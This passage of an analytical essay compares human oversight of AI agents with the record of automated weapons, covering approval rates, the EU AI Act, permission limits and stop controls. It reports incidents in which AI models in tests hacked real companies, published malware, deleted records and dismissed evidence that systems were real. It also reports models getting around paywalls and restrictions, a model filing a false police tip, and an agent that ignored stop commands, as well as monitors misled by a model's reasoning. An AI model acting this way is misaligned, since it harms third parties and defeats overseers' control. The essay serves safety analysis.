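The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic's checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But customers may also review an agent's work later, and the figures would miss this because Anthropic can't see it. "In the loop" is also a looser term here than it is for weapons, because it does not mean that somebody approved the action.

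Independent evidence is more limited. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners in which Pan and colleagues found that agents in regular use tend to be simple and supervised by people. It also cites Sarkar (2025), who found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. Both findings are consistent with Anthropic's results, but neither study tests whether supervisors catch mistakes.

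Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells the agent and benefits when people interrupt it less. Its study found that many users abandon step-by-step approval when they can, but it did not establish that the alternative is as safe, because it did not compare how much harm occurred under each setting. Anthropic notes that software is a favourable case because people can test code before they release it, but users can't test an email or a purchase in the same way.

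### Security tests that reached real systems

The most serious incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened in tests where nobody was approving actions. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and a much longer analysis in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

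All four were hacking exercises from the same outside partner. The models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target, and they ran without the safeguards against hacking that come with released models. They were told they had no internet access, but their instructions did not list which systems were part of the exercise or limit where they could look. The test environment's isolation failed because somebody had misconfigured it, which let the models reach the internet.

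| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped after concluding that they were real |
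| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task |

The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody stopped them. Anthropic found the first three cases only afterwards, by searching about 141,000 records of earlier tests. That search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The fourth incident took place in January but was not discovered until August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe.

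In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. In September, it judged that the models had also misbehaved by explaining away evidence that the systems were real and by pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context, and the copies labelled 79% of them as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated responses as probably real about 1% of the time.

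Both explanations seem right. The incident would not have happened if the isolation had worked, as Anthropic also believes. But a misconfigured network does not explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it described as real in its own reasoning.

In one follow-up experiment, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points shortly before its harmful actions and inserted a message telling it to use only the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next step, 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier, and never when there was no message. An instruction at the beginning of a long task may therefore have much less effect by the time it matters. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the internal research model. But these were unusual situations, and Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 in the middle of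 an attack, so the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary work.

Anthropic has since changed its monitoring. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that checks actions in real time and can block an action, end the task and alert a person. The company also made its test environments harder to escape and set requirements for partners who run unreleased models without safeguards. METR, which evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate independently, with access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks.

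In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. The newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so in roughly 30%.

In a similar incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, so there was no failure of isolation. This was its normal practice at the time, but it no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This is one of the few agent incidents for which a rate can be calculated, because the total number of runs is public. The rate, about 21%, applies only to that exercise, in which the model's safeguards had been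 removed.

### Forms, fees and a false police tip

The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) were much milder and closer to what an ordinary browsing agent does. Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

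In the best documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report. The model was instructed never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip about someone seen near the scene.

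The only limit on the model was a list of forbidden actions, so no technical barrier failed. Whoever wrote the list had thought about purchases and passwords but apparently not about forms that anyone may fill in, so the list didn't forbid submitting one. A rule against submitting anything without approval would have forbidden the tip, but it would also have stopped many harmless tasks.

The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, when Anthropic told them. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The spam filter prevented any harm, and neither Anthropic nor the police noticed the tip at the time. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

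In other cases, the model did encounter a restriction. In one, it submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Such an agent can look for another way when an action is blocked, so blocking one action gives less protection than it appears to.

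On 25 October Reuters' *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count information behind paywall, Axios reports* (2026) described a similar event in which Claude, during training, bypassed a paywall and collected public vote totals from the state of Georgia without human authorisation. This may be one of the fee cases in the October report, but that report did not name the agencies and nobody has confirmed the link.

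Most of the October cases came from the review that began in July. Rijo, in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of records it had reviewed or the share of runs affected. Readers therefore can't tell whether the false tip was one error in a thousand runs or one in ten million. The review was still under way, and Anthropic said it would report new cases.

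Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also began changing its training and notified the affected agencies. Cutting off internet access is an effective limit only for tests that don't need it, and a customer who wants an agent to book a flight has to leave it on.

### Using a second model to review actions

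Developers have started giving some of the approval work to another AI model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks what the agent is about to do, blocks actions it judges dangerous, and lets the rest go ahead without asking the user. This is a middle course between requiring the user to approve every action and letting the agent act unchecked, and it keeps a check in place when the user is asleep or has stopped reading approval requests.

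The reviewing model can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one. Blocking harmless actions wastes time and may lead users to return to full auto-approval. A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous action.

Anthropic tested several reviewers on the three security incidents it had studied in depth. The auto-mode classifiers would have blocked two of them, and the classifiers against hacking in Claude Fable 5, a general-use model, would have blocked all three. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors catch these behaviours reliably, and Rijo reports that the new tooling also blocked every case in the October report. These results are encouraging, but three incidents are far too few to estimate an error rate. Anthropic also knew what had happened in each incident before it ran the tests, so the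 results are weaker evidence of how well the monitors would catch unfamiliar cases.

A different monitor reads an agent's written reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated and nobody was being harmed. A reviewer that looked only at the agent's actions would avoid this mistake, but it would lose some evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

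### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
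- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, for example in policing. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

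Outside the biometric rule, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. An agent that acts without asking could comply if a competent person understands it, watches it and can stop it in time. This is close to the approach Anthropic recommends. A provider can easily demonstrate a stop button, but the requirements on understanding and automation bias are harder to meet, because showing that a supervisor will recognise a mistake takes evidence about real supervisors that interruption rates don't provide.

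Most coding agents probably fall outside the article, because the high-risk category covers listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. The same general-purpose agent could come under the rules if an employer used it to screen job applicants. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not govern the weapons discussed earlier.

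As adopted, the Act applied Article 14 to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a provider's deadline depends on that amendment and on how its system is used.

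## Applying the weapons record to AI agents

Like an air defence commander, someone setting up oversight of an AI agent has to decide what the machine may do alone, when a person must approve, and who can stop it. The following procedure is an inference from the weapons record. Nobody appears to have tested it as a whole, and the weapons cases support some steps much better than others.

1. List what the agent can do.
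2. Find out what happens to each action if nobody responds.
3. Set limits by type of action.
4. Reserve human decisions for cases where a person has enough time and information.
5. Test the stop control.
6. Train reviewers on the machine's typical errors.
7. Record near misses.

### Listing actions and checking what silence does

The list should cover everything the agent's access allows, not just what its task requires. An agent that sorts email through an account with full rights can also delete email. Likewise, militaries had to know what else the Phalanx gun could engage before they could restrict its land version to incoming projectiles.

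That case only partly supports the step, because the list for a gun is short. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, since developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions. A supervisor can still list the accounts, tools and passwords the agent can use, and the worst thing each would allow. Tools that run code need particular care. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026).

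When a supervisor doesn't intervene, a system can act in a way the supervisor doesn't expect. This apparently happened in 2003, when an order to ready Patriot launchers led to a missile being fired. What a system does without intervention can also change over time. The Army at first told crews not to use Patriot's automatic mode, but by 2002, according to CSET, its guidance made that mode the default.

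Claude Code has made a similar change. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on most paid plans would start in auto mode, where most actions wait only for an automatic check and not for a person's answer. A supervisor can learn what the system does when nobody answers by leaving a harmless request unanswered, and should repeat the test after every update. The Patriot case supports this step well, although published accounts disagree about exactly what the command centre ordered.

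### Setting limits by type of action

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends assigning an explicit oversight rule to each kind of consequential action, such as payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders. Researchers have proposed similar rules for weapons. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) extends that standard from weapons to autonomous systems in general and describes a scheme of if-then rules. The "if" part covers the mission, the place and how the system works. The "then" part specifies what a person must do, whereas in an Aegis doctrine statement it specifies what the machine does.

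Such limits fail when they are too broad, as Patriot's missile criteria were when a battery shot down the Tornado. Users of coding agents also write overly broad rules. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands without approval, and that most of these users had a rule that in effect allowed any command.

The Tornado case is good evidence for narrow limits, but it doesn't show that limits protect better than approving each action. In the most direct test with agents, limits protected less well. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who approved each action blocked about 60% of the seven, while those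 who first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%.

The rules themselves let little through. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan could not establish why they approved more than the other group did. Preset limits therefore protect a supervisor only if some of them are set to "never". But nobody in the experiment decided on more than 18 actions, so it is weak evidence about supervisors who face hundreds.

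Limits on single actions can also miss harmful combinations. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) warns that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, a company might allow its agent to read customer records and to email a supplier, without meaning to let it email those records to the supplier.

### Choosing what a person decides

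Captain Rogers of *Vincennes* held fire for about 90 extra seconds, but nobody used that time to check the airliner's altitude on a display. The case strongly supports giving reviewers independent information. It is weaker evidence about whether more time helps, since a crew that was not fighting gunboats might have used the delay better.

Someone reviewing an agent's payment should see the payee, the amount and the original invoice, not just the agent's account of them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that the system that acted may also write the justification for its action. It recommends concentrating human attention where uncertainty is high, where an action affects other people, and before changes that are consequential and hard to reverse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that the request show whether the user can undo the action.

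Reviewing a plan before the agent starts may be a better use of attention than approving its steps. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that people engage more with plans, although they may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. Someone reviewing a plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a later command, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, so payments would still need a separate check.

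### An example with 200 requests a day

Suppose an agent handles a small company's accounts and makes 200 requests a day. An employee who spends 20 seconds reviewing each one needs 67 minutes a day. The company then sets limits that decide 190 of the requests without the employee's review. The agent may read invoices, draft replies and edit documents that keep their old versions, but it may never delete anything. The other 10 requests are payments and messages to new recipients. The employee can spend five minutes on each, long enough to phone a supplier about a changed bank account, and needs 50 minutes a day.

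But the software that applies the limits may misclassify a harmful action. For example, the agent might change a folder's settings so that customers' bank details become public, and the software might count this as editing a document. The action would then go ahead without anyone seeing it, whereas the employee would previously have had 20 seconds to notice.

If the limits wrongly allow a share *m* of harmful requests, and the employee catches a share *q* of those that arrive for review, the company stops (1 − *m*) × *q* of all harmful requests. Yan also tested a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by consequence, and it missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. With that figure for *m* and an invented 80% for *q*, the company stops 0.86 × 0.8, or 69%.

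A test by Anthropic gives a rough idea of how often people catch a dangerous request when they approve requests quickly. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

| | Approve all 200 | Preset limits and 10 reviews |
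|---|---|---|
| Employee's time per day | 67 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Attention to a harmful request the limits sort correctly | 20 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Attention to a harmful request the limits misclassify | 20 seconds | None |
| Chance of stopping a harmful request | 14% | 69% |
| Chance of stopping a misclassified action that recurs daily, within five days | 52% | 0% |

On these figures, the limits would have to miss more than 83% of harmful requests before having a person review every request became safer. The comparison probably overstates the limits' advantage. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than an employee would, and Anthropic was arguing for its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. An employee who caught 75% of harmful requests, spending 20 seconds on each, would do better than the limits.

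The last row of the table shows a different kind of loss, the chance that a person who misses something on Monday will notice it on Thursday. A fixed rule makes the same mistake every day. The 52% treats each day as an independent chance to notice, which overstates the odds for someone who has already approved the action once. The company could use the 17 minutes it saves to check 50 of the 190 settled requests for 20 seconds each. Each of the 190 would then have a 26% chance of being checked, but only afterwards, when someone may already have copied the bank details.

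Fatigue strengthens the case for fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every harmful action up to a certain number of requests, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. If the decline starts after 25 requests, the employee in the example would catch about 38% of harmful actions scattered among the 200 requests, but all of those among the 10. The conclusion that asking a person about everything can be less safe than asking about some things follows from this assumed decline, which was not measured in people.

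### Stopping the agent

*Gettysburg* shows that people with the authority to stop an attack may not use it in time. The US Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", according to Seck, yet the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The case supports rehearsing the whole sequence, from the person who notices a problem to the machine that has to stop. It provides less evidence about the control itself, because people caused most of the delay.

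Controls on AI agents may fail too. A safety researcher at Meta told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox and carried on when she told it to stop. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), by Paul Scharre, discusses this incident alongside the Patriot shootdowns. A typed request to stop is only another instruction, which the model may not follow. Ending the program or canceling its access to the account is a firmer control because it doesn't depend on what the model does next. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that people must be able to restore a safe state.

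Testers could start the agent on a long, harmless task, have somebody report a fault, and count the actions the agent completes after the report before it stops. If stopping takes five minutes, an agent that spreads 200 actions over eight hours would complete about two more, while an agent deleting ten emails a second would delete another 3,000.

### Training reviewers and recording near misses

Before 2003 the Army trained Patriot crews through what its board of inquiry called "rote drills". Hawley recommends training crews on "tough cases" and letting them learn from experience when to trust the system. The Patriot record is good evidence that poor training is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that practising known errors will prepare people for new ones, because similar mistakes continued in tests after the Army changed its training.

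Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results. Training also goes out of date when the software changes. CSET describes Tesla drivers receiving new driver-assistance software with written notes but no test or certification, and recommends that organisations set standards for what users must understand. An agent's reviewers may need new examples of errors whenever its model changes.

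The near misses of the 1991 Gulf War show what can happen when nobody follows up warnings. Hawley writes that the Army did not act on them and later reduced its crews' training and experience. But the reports of near misses were anecdotal, and Hawley was writing after the shootdowns, so the case can't show that better records would have prevented them.

An agent's supervisor can record every refused request, every automatic block, every harmful action found later, and the total number of actions. These entries should come from the raw log. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking an agent's summaries against that log because the two can differ.

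### Why weapons may be a poor model

Most air defence weapons can do only a few things to a few known types of target, whereas an agent's possible actions are open-ended. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), Davidovic argues that people had to program the goals of earlier military systems in advance, but an agent built on a language model can interpret a goal stated in plain words and choose its own intermediate steps. A commander might tell it that one of several trucks holds a hostage and ask which one. Davidovic thinks this moves so much of the judgement to the machine that some such agents should have no part in decisions to use lethal force. If that is right, procedures borrowed from older weapons may be too weak for agents in those roles.

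Unlike these weapons, agents also fail by trying to get around whatever blocks them. Patriot misidentified aircraft, but a battery with its launchers on standby did not look for another way to fire. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents are designed to try alternatives after a user refuses a request, and Anthropic's incidents in 2026 included models working around restrictions. In one internal case, after an upload to a company drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but the automatic check blocked it.

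The weapons record offers no precedent for what should happen after a refusal, so a supervisor needs an additional rule for it. In auto mode, for example, Claude Code returns to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. CNAS raises the more serious possibility that a model might secretly work against its user, which would call for new ways to evaluate and monitor it.

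Other differences make AI agents easier to supervise than weapons. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, but most payments can wait a few hours. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers also review and correct an agent's work afterwards, which cannot undo a mistaken missile launch. The best argument for automatic fire, that people are too slow, seldom applies to agents. Companies that let an agent act without approval usually do so for convenience or to cut costs.

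Agents are also much easier to study than weapons. Patriot fired at 11 targets in the 2003 war, while Anthropic could show a dangerous command to more than a thousand people. Where such experiments exist, they are usually better evidence about agents than the weapons cases are.

### Why the supervisor's difficulties are similar

The reply is that the person's job has changed less than the machine has. In Military Times in March 2026, Mikey Dickerson, who founded the US government's Digital Service, accepted that AI behaves less predictably than earlier software but argued that it is "not different in the ways that matter most". His example is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine. It stopped so often with unexplained errors that operators got used to pressing a key to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Six patients received overdoses and three died.

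Hawley anticipated the objection in 2017, when he wondered whether developers of self-driving cars were ignoring older systems because they thought their own technology was better. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea of a human in the loop partly to autonomous weapons. They think supervision is becoming harder because agents produce more material than people can review, and because using agents erodes the skills needed to review it. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that an agent takes actions a person has to authorise, whereas a search engine returns results for a person to judge.

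The reply is convincing about people, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, much as Mackworth's volunteers missed more signals the longer they kept watch. But the reply doesn't address the objections about the machine. The steps on silence, stopping, training and near misses therefore seem to apply well to AI agents, while the steps on listing actions and setting limits need evidence from agents.

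Patriot crews and the people who review an AI agent's requests can both stop paying attention, but for opposite reasons. A crew may wait all day for one dangerous track, while a reviewer may face hundreds of requests. Regular test signals help someone who has too little to do. Planted errors, the equivalent test for a reviewer, would add to the load of someone handling 200 requests a day unless the company first cut the number of requests.
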